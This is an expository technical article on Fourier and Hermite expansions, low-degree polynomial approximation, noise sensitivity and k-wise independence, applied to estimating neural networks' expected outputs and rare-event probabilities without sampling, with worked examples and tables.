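# Fourier and low-degree polynomial methods for predicting neural network output statistics

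## Expected outputs, Fourier expansions and degree

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. It passes a list of numbers through layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Once training has fixed the weights, each input has one definite output. Many questions about a network concern a whole range of inputs, such as what the output is on average, how much it varies, or how often something rare happens. Researchers usually answer these questions by running the network on many random inputs. With Fourier and low-degree polynomial methods, they try to work out the answers from the weights instead. They write the network, or pieces of it, as a sum of polynomial terms, sort the terms by how many inputs each one multiplies together, and keep only those with few inputs.

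In 1923, Joseph Walsh introduced the expansion that these methods use. It became a major tool of theoretical computer science after Kahn, Kalai and Linial applied it to voting-like functions in 1988. Most of the work using it to predict the average output of a given network dates from 2025 and 2026.

### The problem and the sampling baseline

Let f be a network with fixed weights, and let its inputs x be drawn from a chosen distribution. The *expected output*, written E[f], is the average of f(x) over that distribution. The variance, E[f²] − E[f]², requires two averages. A tail probability is the average of a function that equals 1 when the output has the property of interest and 0 otherwise. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines *low probability estimation* as the task of efficiently estimating how often a model's output satisfies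 a formal yes-or-no property when the probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. Because all three quantities are built from averages, a good method for estimating averages can in principle estimate each of them, although squaring or thresholding the output can make the function harder to approximate.

*Sampling* means drawing N independent inputs, running the network on each and averaging the outputs. Its mean squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N. This formula does not involve the network's input dimension, which is a large part of why sampling is so hard to beat. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) divides every method's squared error by the variance of a single output. In these units, sampling has a mean squared error of exactly 1/N for any network. Sampling requires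 N forward passes (runs of the network), each of which takes time proportional to n² for a fully connected network of width n and fixed depth. Reaching a squared error of ε² in these units therefore takes time proportional to n²/ε².

The same formula is much less reassuring for rare events. If an event has probability p, sampling has a squared error of about p/N and always answering zero has a squared error of p², so always answering zero is more accurate when p is below 1/N. Wu and Hilton describe the same failure, noting that the sample average is then almost always exactly 0 and cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

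Safety researchers care about this because the failures they worry about most may be too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and note that events this unlikely can become certain to happen eventually when a model is used at large scale. A change in the inputs can also make a rare failure common, and Wu and Hilton give the example of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI alignment group, describes a training scheme in which this problem arises. Engineers would build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for input distributions on which it fires most often, and train the model to lower the detector's expected output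 on them. Each round requires estimating that expected output, and sampling is extremely slow at this when catastrophes are rare. An estimate computed from the weights could let training reduce the probability of a failure that nobody has yet observed. This is still mostly a hope, since Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove their guarantees for networks with random weights and do not expect their method to work well throughout training.

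ARC measures progress against the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that, given a short explanation of a network's structure, some estimator can always do as well as sampling in the same time. In the time of 1/ε² forward passes, its squared error should be at most ε² times the output's variance. ARC also wants the estimator to be *mechanistic*, an informal term meaning that it computes its estimate from the weights without assuming that unseen inputs behave like seen ones. Suppose a network takes n bits, a crude argument suggests an average output of 0, and the output is 1 on all one hundred inputs checked. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further information gives 100/2ⁿ, because it changes the initial estimate of 0 only for the hundred inputs checked. ARC defends this seemingly perverse answer by arguing that if the output really is always 1, there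 is a short reason for it, which the explanation should include.

The expected output is an average over inputs with the weights held fixed, which physicists call a *quenched* average. Theorists of wide random networks have mostly fixed an input and averaged over the random weights, which gives an *annealed* average. In the networks that Wu and colleagues study, the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero. The annealed average of the output is exactly zero for every input, because a last-layer weight is as likely to be positive as negative. But each network typically has a nonzero expected output, which has to be estimated from that network's weights. The researchers average over networks only when scoring an estimator, by taking its mean squared error across several of them.

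### The Fourier expansion for signs

Suppose first that each of the n inputs is a sign, +1 or −1, and that the signs are independent and equally likely to be either. Every function of n signs equals exactly one polynomial of the form

f(x) = Σ c(S) · x_S,

where S runs over all subsets of the inputs and x_S is the product of the signs in S. For the empty set, x_S is the constant 1. No squares appear, because the square of a sign is 1. This is the *Fourier expansion* of f, and the numbers c(S) are its coefficients.

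O'Donnell (2021), a textbook on the analysis of such functions, constructs the expansion directly. For each input pattern a, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 over all inputs equals 1 when x = a and 0 at every other pattern. Multiplying each product by f(a) and summing over all 2ⁿ patterns gives a polynomial that agrees with f everywhere. The construction is impractical as an algorithm for large n, but it shows that the expansion always exists.

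The products x_S are *parities*: each depends only on whether the number of −1s in S is even or odd. Multiply two different parities and the shared signs cancel, which leaves the parity of the inputs that belong to one set and not to the other. Any parity over a nonempty set averages to zero. So if we multiply the whole expansion by one x_S and take the average, every term vanishes except one, and

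c(S) = E[f(x) · x_S].

Each coefficient is an expected value. For the empty set, c(∅) = E[f], so the mean of the function is the constant term of its Fourier expansion.

The same cancellation gives *Parseval's identity*, E[f²] = Σ c(S)². The squared coefficients on nonempty sets sum to the variance. More generally, *Plancherel's identity* gives E[fg], for two functions f and g, as the sum over S of the product of their coefficients on S.

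The *degree* of a term is the number of inputs it multiplies together, and the *weight at degree k* is the sum of the squared coefficients of all degree-k terms. The weights at positive degrees split the variance into parts due to single inputs, pairs, and so on up to all n inputs. If we drop every term above degree d, the average squared difference between f and the remaining polynomial equals the total weight above d, called the *tail weight*. Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* to show that polynomial regression can learn certain networks with few active units per input.

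The majority vote of three signs is small enough to work through by hand. Its output is whichever sign occurs more often, so its mean is 0 by symmetry. The first sign agrees with the majority three times in four, which makes its coefficient 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, and the other two signs have the same coefficient. The product x₁x₂x₃ agrees with the majority only when all three signs are equal, one time in four, so its coefficient is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. The pairs have coefficient zero. Altogether

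Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2 − x₁x₂x₃/2.

Three quarters of the weight is at degree 1 and one quarter is at degree 3. If we drop the cubic term, the remaining linear part equals ±3/2 on a unanimous vote and ±1/2 on a split one, while the true values are ±1. It is off by 1/2 in every case, so the squared error is 1/4, which equals the tail weight.

### The Hermite expansion for Gaussian inputs

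Networks often take real numbers as inputs, and the standard theoretical model draws each input from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Squares no longer disappear, and plain powers do not make a good set of terms. The average of z² is 1, for instance, so a z² term changes the mean and the constant term no longer equals it. *Hermite polynomials* repair this. Start from 1, z, z², z³ and so on, and subtract from each power whatever overlaps with the lower ones under the Gaussian distribution. The first four are

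He₀ = 1, He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z.

Different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated, meaning that E[He_j(z) · He_k(z)] = 0 when j ≠ k. When j = k, the average is k!, so dividing He_k by √(k!) gives it a mean square of 1. With several inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials in the separate inputs, and the degree of a product is the sum of its factors' degrees. Both He₂(z₁) and z₁z₂ therefore have degree 2.

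Every function f with a finite average square has a unique *Hermite expansion* in these polynomials. The rules are the same as for sign inputs, except that the sum may be infinite. Each coefficient is the average of f times the matching normalized polynomial, the constant term is the mean, and the squared coefficients at positive degrees add up to the variance. Cutting the series off at degree d gives the best approximation of degree at most d in mean squared error.

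The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common nonlinear step in networks, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. For a standard Gaussian input, its output has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and variance about 0.341. The degree-1 coefficient is 1/2, so degree 1 has weight 0.25, or 73% of the variance. Degree 2 has weight 1/(4π), about 0.080, or another 23%, and degree 3 has none. A quadratic therefore captures about 97% of the variance of a single unit, but errors can build up when many units are stacked in layers.

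The two expansions are closely related. By the central limit theorem, the sum of M random signs divided by √M is nearly Gaussian for large M. O'Donnell points out that substituting such sums for Gaussian inputs turns a polynomial of degree k into a function of degree at most k on signs. Results for one kind of input therefore often carry over to the other.

### What the low-degree terms are good for

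A function's mean can be hard to predict even when its tail weight is small. The mean is the degree-0 coefficient, so every truncation includes it, and one must know it to write the truncated polynomial down. By definition it is an average over all 2ⁿ sign patterns, and having most of the weight at low degree does not shorten that sum. Knowing the other low-degree terms helps a little with sampling. They average to zero, so subtracting them from each sampled output leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the mean squared error of N samples from the variance divided by N to the tail weight divided by N. For the three-sign majority, this reduces the error by a factor of four.

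The larger gains come when the function is a product or a chain of simpler steps. Let g be the maximum of x₁ and x₂, which is +1 unless both signs are −1. Its expansion is 1/2 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 − x₁x₂/2. Suppose we want the mean of g times the three-sign majority. The two functions have means 1/2 and 0, so an estimate that tracks only means would give 0. The degree-1 terms don't affect either of those means, but they determine the mean of the product. The functions share the terms x₁ and x₂, each with coefficient 1/2 in both expansions, so Plancherel's identity gives the exact value, 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

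ARC's method for products of many random halfspaces (functions that equal 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other) repeats this step. It starts with the constant 1, multiplies by the first factor, replaces the product with its best low-degree approximation, and moves on to the next factor. The constant term of the final approximation is the estimate. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) develops a broader family of estimators that follow activations, the intermediate values inside a network, over an entire input distribution. In ARC's description, such an estimator fits a simple model to each layer in turn. The model may be a low-degree polynomial or a short list of statistics such as means and covariances.

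When two factors depend on separate sets of independent inputs, their Fourier expansions share only the constant term, so the mean of the product is the product of the means. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe detector that fires only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million, so it fires with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling the whole detector would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, whereas sampling the conditions separately takes about three million in total. Real networks will rarely split up so neatly, and the nonconstant terms account for the inputs the parts share.

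Low-degree terms also matter when the input distribution shifts. Suppose the signs stay independent but are no longer fair, and sign i now has mean μᵢ. The new expected output is the old polynomial with μᵢ substituted for xᵢ, because the average of a product of independent signs is the product of their averages. O'Donnell sets the proof as an exercise. An expansion computed once for fair signs therefore gives the mean under every such shift, and a truncated expansion makes a prediction that can't be read from the constant term alone.

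When all three inputs have mean 0.5, the majority has a true mean of 0.75 − 0.0625 = 0.6875, and the degree-1 estimate is 0.75. The parity x₁x₂x₃ has all its weight at degree 3, so any estimate that uses only terms below degree 3 is 0, while the true mean is 0.5³ = 0.125. The table also includes a milder and a stronger shift.

| Mean of each sign | Majority, true mean | Majority, degree-1 estimate | Parity, true mean | Parity, any cut below degree 3 |
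|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1495 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9855 | 1.35 | 0.729 | 0 |

A term of degree k is multiplied by μᵏ, so for a small shift the high-degree terms contribute little in this example. With many inputs, there can be so many high-degree terms that their sum may matter even if each one is tiny. At a mean of 0.9, the degree-1 estimate for the majority is 1.35, although the function never exceeds 1. Tail weight measures the error over fair signs, but a strong shift moves most of the probability onto the unanimous vote (+1, +1, +1), where the truncated polynomial is too large. Similarly, if the mean of a standard Gaussian input moves from 0 to μ, the average of He_k becomes μᵏ.

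Awasthi and colleagues note that a ReLU network with a single hidden layer of s units can compute the parity of up to s of its inputs. Small size alone therefore does not keep a network's weight at low degree, and some other property is needed. For majorities and shallow circuits, theorems bound the tail weight.

The word "degree" has two senses in this field. Here it means degree in the input unless stated otherwise. Statisticians and computer scientists also use it for the degree of a test or an estimator as a polynomial in the observed data. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) surveys work that measures the difficulty of a statistical task by the lowest degree, in this second sense, of any polynomial that solves it. For a network, the observed data may be the weights. For example, when the inputs are fair signs, f(x) = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² equals w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂, which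 has degree 2 in the input. Its mean, w₁² + w₂², has degree 0 in the input and degree 2 in the weights.

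## Majority, shallow circuits and parity

How fast weight falls off with degree varies widely between functions. A majority vote has most of its weight at degree 1 and a tail that shrinks slowly. Small circuits with few layers have tails that shrink very fast, and a parity has all of its weight at the top degree. There are exact formulas or strong theorems for all of these, so they are good test cases for what a small tail implies about an expected output.

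### Majority

The majority vote of n signs, with n odd, flips when every input flips, so every coefficient of even degree is zero, including the mean. The n coefficients at degree 1 are equal by symmetry. Their sum is the average of the product of the majority and x₁ + … + xₙ. This product equals |x₁ + … + xₙ|, whose average is about √(2n/π) for large n by the central limit theorem. Each degree-1 coefficient is therefore about √(2/(πn)), and their squares add up to about 2/π, or 0.637.

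O'Donnell works out the rest of the spectrum. As n grows, the weight at each odd degree k falls towards the coefficient of ρᵏ in the power series of (2/π) arcsin ρ. The limits at degrees 1, 3, 5 and 7 are 0.637, 0.106, 0.048 and 0.028, which together make up about 82% of the variance. The remaining 18% is spread over many higher degrees. When n is much larger than k, the weight above degree k is about 0.51/√k, so halving this weight requires four times the degree. A polynomial needs a degree of about 26 to leave out only 10% of the variance, and about 2,600 to leave out only 1%.

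### Noise sensitivity

Exact formulas like these are rare. A more general way to bound a tail is to ask how easily small random changes to the input alter the output. The *noise sensitivity* of a function f with values ±1, at noise rate δ, is the probability that f changes when each input sign flips independently with probability δ. Flipping shrinks the correlation between a product of k signs and its original value to (1 − 2δ)ᵏ, so high-degree terms suffer most. Writing W_k for the weight at degree k,

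NS_δ(f) = ½ Σ (1 − (1 − 2δ)ᵏ) · W_k,

where the sum runs over all degrees k. No term is negative, and above degree d the factor in front of W_k is at least 1 − (1 − 2δ)ᵈ. Hence

weight above degree d ≤ 2 · NS_δ(f) / (1 − (1 − 2δ)ᵈ).

Awasthi and colleagues rely on this inequality, which they credit to Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio. With δ = 1/d, the inequality bounds the tail above degree d by about 2.3 times the noise sensitivity at rate 1/d.

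A *halfspace*, or threshold function, is a weighted vote that outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − θ. *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* (Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm, 1999) showed that weighted votes are stable under noise, bounding the probability that noise at rate δ changes the output by a constant times δ^(1/4). *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority* (Peres) improved the bound to 2√δ for any weights, threshold and number of inputs. The square root is the best possible rate, because a large simple majority changes with probability arccos(1 − 2δ)/π, which is close to (2/π)√δ for small δ. At a noise rate of 1%, the majority changes about 6.4% of the time, while Peres's bound is 20%.

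O'Donnell's version of the argument is especially short. Let δ = 1/m for a whole number m. Put each input at random into one of m groups, then pick a group at random and flip all its signs. Each input flips with probability 1/m, independently of the others, as the definition requires. Fix the groups and a starting string, and give each group one extra sign that multiplies all its members. The output is then a threshold function of these m group signs. For any threshold function, the chance that flipping one sign changes the output equals the absolute value of that sign's degree-1 coefficient. The squares of the m coefficients add up to at most 1, so the coefficients' absolute values add up to at most √m. Flipping a randomly chosen group therefore changes the output with probability at most √m/m = √δ.

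Together with the tail inequality, this implies that every halfspace has Fourier weight at most C/√d above degree d, where C is a universal constant. Up to a constant factor, majority has the heaviest tail of any halfspace.

An intersection of s halfspaces accepts an input only if all s of them do. Noise can change its output only by changing the output of at least one halfspace, so its noise sensitivity is at most s times the bound for a single halfspace. Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio used the resulting bound, of order s√δ, in 2004 for arbitrary functions of s halfspaces. With this bound, the tail falls below ε by a degree of order s²/ε². For intersections, Daniel Kane improved the factor s to √(log s) in 2014, which lowers the degree to order log(s)/ε².

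The improvement is possible because a halfspace that rejects few strings has low average sensitivity, which is the average number of input bits whose individual flips would change its output. A lemma of Kane's, quoted by Awasthi and colleagues, bounds the average sensitivity of a halfspace that rejects a fraction p of all strings by a constant times p√(n log(1/p)). If s halfspaces each reject a fraction 1/s, their sensitivities add up to at most order √(n log s), compared with s√n from the cruder count. ARC's method of multiplying random halfspaces one at a time works on products of this kind.

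### Shallow circuits

A *constant-depth circuit* consists of alternating layers of AND and OR gates. A gate may take any number of inputs, the bottom layer reads the input signs and their negations, and the number of layers D stays fixed as n grows. Let s be the number of gates. In 1989, Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that the tail weight of such a circuit is at most ε above degree

O(log(s/ε))^(D−1) · log(1/ε).

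If s is polynomial in n and ε is fixed, this bound is a power of log n. It also grows much more slowly as ε shrinks than the degree required for majority does. Cutting the permitted tail from 1/100 to 1/10,000 multiplies the degree required for majority by 10,000, but multiplies the bound for circuits by at most about 2^D.

The proof simplifies the circuit by a *random restriction*, which leaves each input free with a small probability p and fixes all the others to random signs. Because one true input makes an OR gate true and one false input makes an AND gate false, most gates near the bottom become constants. Johan Håstad's *switching lemma* makes this precise for two layers. Suppose a formula is an OR of ANDs, each reading at most w inputs. After the restriction, a decision tree can compute what remains by reading one input at a time, choosing the next based on the values read so far.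 The probability that every such tree needs to read k or more inputs in the worst case is at most (5pw)ᵏ. This bound does not depend on n or the number of ANDs. With w = 3 and p = 1/30, the probability of needing ten or more inputs is below one in a thousand.

A decision tree that reads few inputs can be written either as an OR of small ANDs or as an AND of small ORs, so the proof swaps the order of the bottom two layers. The second layer from the bottom then has the same kind of gate as the layer above it, and merging them removes one layer from the circuit. After D − 1 restrictions, with high probability, the whole circuit has become a decision tree that reads fewer than k inputs and therefore has degree below k, where k is about log(1/ε).

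The last step is to bound the original circuit's weight on large sets. A restriction turns the product of the signs in a set S into the product of those still free. Let p now be the probability that an input stays free through all the restrictions. A set of more than 3k/p inputs keeps at least k of them free with probability at least 1/3. If the original circuit had substantial weight on sets that large, the restricted circuit would often have substantial weight at degree k or above, which almost never happens. Since 1/p is of order log(s/ε)^(D−1), the cutoff 3k/p has the form stated in the theorem.

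### Parity

The parity of all n signs, x₁x₂⋯xₙ, has one nonzero Fourier coefficient, which has degree n and equals 1. The best approximation of any lower degree is the constant 0, whose squared error is the entire variance. Flipping any single input changes the output. With 100 inputs and a noise rate of 1%, parity changes 43% of the time, and this approaches 50% as n grows.

A restriction does not help either, because it leaves a parity of the free inputs, perhaps with its sign reversed. O'Donnell uses the theorem of Linial, Mansour and Nisan to turn this contrast into a lower bound. If a depth-D circuit agrees with parity on more than half of the inputs by any fixed margin, its size must be at least exponential in n^(1/(D−1)). Small constant-depth circuits cannot compute majority either, since its average sensitivity grows like √n and theirs only like a power of log s. A single layer of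 n ReLU units can compute parity, though this does not show that training would find the right weights.

### When low-order moments fix the expected output

On uniform inputs the mean is the constant term, and the tail has no effect on it. The tail matters when the inputs depend on one another. In that case, do the low-order *moments* of the inputs (the averages of products of up to k signs) alone determine the expected output?

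The standard way to study this is to compare the uniform distribution with distributions that share its low-order moments. A distribution on n signs is *k-wise independent* if any k of the signs are fair and independent. Every product of between 1 and k different signs then averages zero, as it does under the uniform distribution, but longer products need not. If f has degree at most k, its expected output is the same under every k-wise independent distribution. More generally, a distribution *fools* a function f with error ε if f's expected output under it differs from the uniform value by at most ε.

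Parity is the extreme case of failure. If we draw n − 1 independent fair signs and set the last sign to their product, every string has an even number of minus signs, and any n − 1 of its signs are fair and independent. Parity equals 1 on all these strings but averages 0 on uniform strings. Someone who measured every moment of these inputs except the degree-n moment would predict 0 and be off by 1.

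The same strings are a useful test for any other function f. Sampling only even strings doubles the probability of each one and makes odd strings impossible, which multiplies the uniform probabilities by 1 + x₁x₂⋯xₙ. The expected output of f therefore changes from c(∅) to c(∅) plus the coefficient on the product of all n signs. For the majority of three, c(∅) is 0 and this coefficient is −1/2. Of the four even strings, the unanimous one gives +1 and the other three give −1, so the average is −1/2, as expected. With 101 voters, this coefficient is only about 0.08.

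A small tail weight does not guarantee a small error in the mean under a k-wise independent distribution. Tail weight measures squared error averaged over uniform inputs, and a k-wise independent distribution may put all its probability on the few inputs where the error is large. Diakonikolas, Gopalan and colleagues (2009), in *Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces*, note that standard constructions produce k-wise independent strings from only O(k log n) random bits. Such a distribution uses at most n^O(k) of the 2ⁿ strings. Let f equal 1 on those strings and 0 elsewhere. For fixed k and large n, the constant 0 approximates f with negligible squared error under uniform inputs, and the mean of f is almost exactly 0 under uniform inputs but 1 under the k-wise independent distribution.

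To rule this out, we need some control at every input, which *sandwiching polynomials* provide. These are two polynomials of degree at most k, with q_low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ q_up(x) for every string x, whose uniform means are each within ε of the uniform mean of f. Under any k-wise independent distribution, the mean of f is at most the mean of q_up, which equals the uniform mean of q_up because q_up has degree at most k. The mean of f therefore exceeds its uniform mean by at most ε, and q_low gives the matching bound from below. Louay Bazzi introduced this criterion, and Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that it is also necessary. If no such pair exists, some k-wise independent distribution moves the mean of f by more than ε.

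For the majority of three signs, the polynomials (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 1)/2 and (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)/2 bound the majority from above and below with ε = 1/2. So if each sign has mean zero, the expected majority lies between −1/2 and 1/2, however the signs depend on one another. The uniform distribution over even-parity strings reaches −1/2, so also knowing all the pairwise moments would not narrow the range. The linear truncation has a squared error of only 1/4, but its error in the mean can be as large as 1/2.

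Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that k-wise independence fools every halfspace with error ε once k is of order log²(1/ε)/ε², regardless of n or the weights. They first treat halfspaces in which no single weight dominates. The weighted sum is then nearly Gaussian, so they can apply a polynomial in one variable that sandwiches the sign function. For the other halfspaces, they sort the weights by size and set aside roughly the 1/ε² largest. If the remaining weights are well balanced, the first argument applies for each setting of the inputs with large weights. Otherwise, the weights fall so steeply that the inputs with large weights nearly always determine the output. The bound is close to optimal, because Benjamini, Gurel-Gurevich and Peled had earlier shown that k must be at least of order 1/(ε² log(1/ε)) for simple majority.

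In principle, this makes it possible to compute a halfspace's mean without randomness, by averaging its output over every string that a k-wise independent generator can produce. That takes n raised to a power of order log²(1/ε)/ε² evaluations, while sampling takes about 1/ε², so sampling is the better way to estimate the mean. *Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* (2010) extends the guarantee to intersections and other combinations of halfspaces, and to independent inputs that are not fair signs. The required k grows polynomially with the size and depth of the combination.

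For constant-depth circuits, Linial and Nisan conjectured in 1990 that k equal to a power of log n is enough. Their tail theorem with Mansour did not prove this, because it bounds only the squared error. Bazzi proved the conjecture for circuits of depth two, and in 2009 Mark Braverman proved it for every constant depth. The table compares the degree needed for a small tail with the independence needed for an accurate mean. The independence column assumes a polynomial-size circuit and a fixed ε.

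| | Majority | Constant-depth circuit | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree at which the tail weight falls to ε | about 0.26/ε² | a power of log n | n |
| Independence that fixes the mean to within ε | about 1/ε², up to a logarithm | a power of log n | n |

In these examples the two requirements grow in much the same way, but the function built from the generator's own strings shows that they can diverge completely.

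### Learning the coefficients from samples

When a function has a small tail, its low-degree part can be learned from random examples. The *low-degree algorithm* of Linial, Mansour and Nisan draws N uniform strings, runs the function on each, and estimates every coefficient up to degree d by averaging f(x) · x_S over the sample. It then uses the estimated polynomial to predict the function's value on new inputs. If the function has values ±1, the sign of the polynomial is wrong on a fraction of inputs no larger than the polynomial's mean squared error.

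There are about n^d coefficients up to degree d; for n = 100 and d = 3 the exact count is 166,751. The same N examples can be used to estimate all of them. If f stays between −1 and 1, each estimate has an expected squared error of at most 1/N, so the expected total error is at most the tail weight plus about n^d/N. Bringing the n^d/N term below ε takes roughly n^d/ε examples, times a logarithmic factor if the algorithm must succeed with high probability.

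For polynomial-size constant-depth circuits, d is a power of log n, and the running time is n raised to that power. O'Donnell reports that, if factoring certain integers is hard enough, no algorithm can do fundamentally better, even one that chooses its own inputs. For halfspaces, the algorithm takes time n^O(1/ε²), which is slower than linear programming, but it also handles functions of several halfspaces. The sparsely active networks of Awasthi and colleagues have s ReLU units, at most k of which are active on any input. The degree required for these networks is polynomial in k and log(ns), divided by ε². For the parity of all n inputs, the algorithm needs d = n.

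None of this reduces the number of examples needed to estimate the mean, since the algorithm's estimate of the constant term is the ordinary sample average. The algorithm needs the extra examples to estimate the other coefficients.

For more than thirty years, the best known number of examples needed to learn bounded functions of degree at most d was essentially n^d. Iyer and colleagues lowered it to about n^(d−1) in 2021. Soon afterwards, Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, showed that a number proportional to log n is enough when d and ε are fixed. They made a small change to the algorithm. After estimating all the coefficients to a modest accuracy b, they set to zero every estimate smaller in magnitude than b(1 + √(d+1)). Estimating all n^d coefficients to within b simultaneously takes only about log(n^d)/b² examples.

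Discarding the small coefficients is safe because a bounded low-degree function cannot have many coefficients of moderate size. For example, if a linear function stays between −1 and 1, the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most 1, since some input makes all the terms positive at once. At most 1/t of them can therefore exceed t, and the squares of the rest add up to at most t. Neither bound depends on n. For higher degrees d, the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality, from the 1930s, gives a similar guarantee by bounding the sum of |c(S)|^(2d/(d+1)).

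The procedure needs fewer examples but no less computing time, because it still calculates about n^d averages. The number of examples also grows like 1/ε^(d+1), a much steeper dependence on accuracy than before. Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck (2022), in *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials*, proved that any algorithm needs at least about 2^d log n examples at a fixed accuracy, even if it can choose them, so the logarithm is unavoidable. Learning such a function exactly still takes as many queries as there are coefficients. *Quantum and classical low-degree learning via a dimension-free Remez inequality* (2023) extends the thresholding method to inputs with more than two possible values and to quantum systems.

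Functions in practice seldom have an exact degree, but Eskenazis and colleagues show that the result still holds, with a weaker guarantee, for functions with a small tail. If the tail above degree d has weight t, their guarantee for general bounded functions allows an error of order d² log(d)/log(1/t), so the tail must be exponentially small for the error to be small. A related theorem for ±1-valued functions covers constant-depth circuits because their tails shrink fast enough, and the number of examples needed to learn a circuit of fixed size and depth then grows only like log n. Majority's tail shrinks too slowly for this theorem, and Eskenazis and colleagues leave open whether a similar reduction in examples is possible for halfspaces.

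## Intersections of random halfspaces and other random products

A halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin contains half of all directions, so its indicator function has mean 1/2. The mean of a product of many such indicators depends on the angles between the halfspaces, and ARC made estimating it the first test of whether an estimator could match sampling without running random inputs. Given k fixed directions v₁, …, v_k, drawn at random in n-dimensional space, the task is to estimate the probability that a random vector x satisfies v_t · x ≥ 0 for every t. If the directions are the weights of a one-layer ReLU network, this is the probability that all k neurons are active at once.

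Averaged over all draws of the directions, the probability is exactly 2⁻ᵏ. For a particular draw, it is higher if the directions cluster and lower if they spread apart. Sampling tests 1/ε² random vectors against k directions with n coordinates each, which takes time proportional to kn/ε². A competing estimator must match sampling's mean squared error, averaged over draws of the directions, in about the same time.

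### Multiplying in one halfspace at a time

Let h_t(x) equal 1 when v_t · x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. ARC's algorithm multiplies these functions one at a time, starting from the constant 1. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of degree at most d in mean squared error. The mean of the last polynomial is the estimate.

With d = 1, the first few rounds are short enough to do by hand. Take x to be Gaussian, which changes nothing about the probability, since only the direction of x matters. Multiplying 1 by h₁ gives h₁, and its projection is

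1/2 + a(v₁ · x), where a = 1/√(2π), about 0.399.

Now multiply by h₂. The mean of h₂ is 1/2, and the mean of (v₁ · x)h₂ is aρ, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between v₁ and v₂. The estimate for two halfspaces is therefore

1/4 + ρ/(2π).

The exact probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), so the algorithm replaces arcsin ρ with the first term of its power series. Allowing degree 3 adds the next term, ρ³/6.

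| Angle between the directions | Exact probability | Estimate, d = 1 | Estimate, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.3° (cosine 0.1) | 0.26594 | 0.26592 | 0.26594 |
| 60° | 0.3333 | 0.3296 | 0.3329 |
| 30° | 0.4167 | 0.3878 | 0.4051 |
| 0° | 0.5000 | 0.4092 | 0.4357 |

Adding a third halfspace requires the linear part of the second polynomial as well as its mean. That linear part is (a/2)(v₁ + v₂) · x. Multiplying by h₃ and averaging gives an estimate of 1/8 plus 1/(4π) times the sum of the three pairwise cosines. The exact probability replaces each cosine with its arcsine. For three directions at 60° to one another, the estimate is 0.244 and the true probability is 0.25. Tracking only the means would give 0.125.

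The estimates are poor when two directions nearly coincide, but random directions in many dimensions rarely do. Their cosines are typically about 1/√n, or 0.1 when n = 100, which is the case in the first row of the table.

ARC sets d to the largest whole number for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². With n = 100 and a budget equal to 10,000 samples, d is 2 and the polynomial has 5,151 coefficients. Finding the best polynomial by ordinary linear regression would require multiplying a matrix with about 1/ε² rows and columns by a vector in every round, which takes about 1/ε⁴ steps, far too many. ARC reduces the number of steps by writing the polynomials in the Hermite basis. This works because h_t depends on x only through v_t · x, so in coordinates with v_t as one of the axes, multiplying by h_t changes only the degree along that axis.

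The total running time is of order k(log 1/ε)²/ε². This is longer than sampling's kn/ε² only when 1/ε is larger than 2^√n. ARC is interested in the range where 1/ε is a power of n, which is far smaller.

### Deciding what to keep

The same procedure applies to any function of the form

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) ⋯ F(c_k, x),

where F is simple and c₁, …, c_k are random. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, a post from May 2026, treats halfspaces, random logical formulas and random permanents as cases of it. The method is an instance of what Wu's thesis named a *deduction-projection estimator*. The deduction step carries out one piece of the computation exactly, here by multiplying in one factor. The projection step then simplifies the result, because exact descriptions would otherwise grow exponentially. Cumulant propagation, ARC's method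 for deep random networks, alternates the same two steps with layers in place of factors.

The estimate's accuracy depends on what the projection discards. Partway through the product, let g be the product of the factors already multiplied in and f the product of those still to come. The goal is to estimate E[fg], so the only error that matters when replacing g with a simpler function g̃ is the difference between E[fg̃] and E[fg]. The estimator has not yet processed f, but its designer knows f's distribution. ARC calls the problem of choosing g̃ under these conditions *mechanistic L² sketching*.

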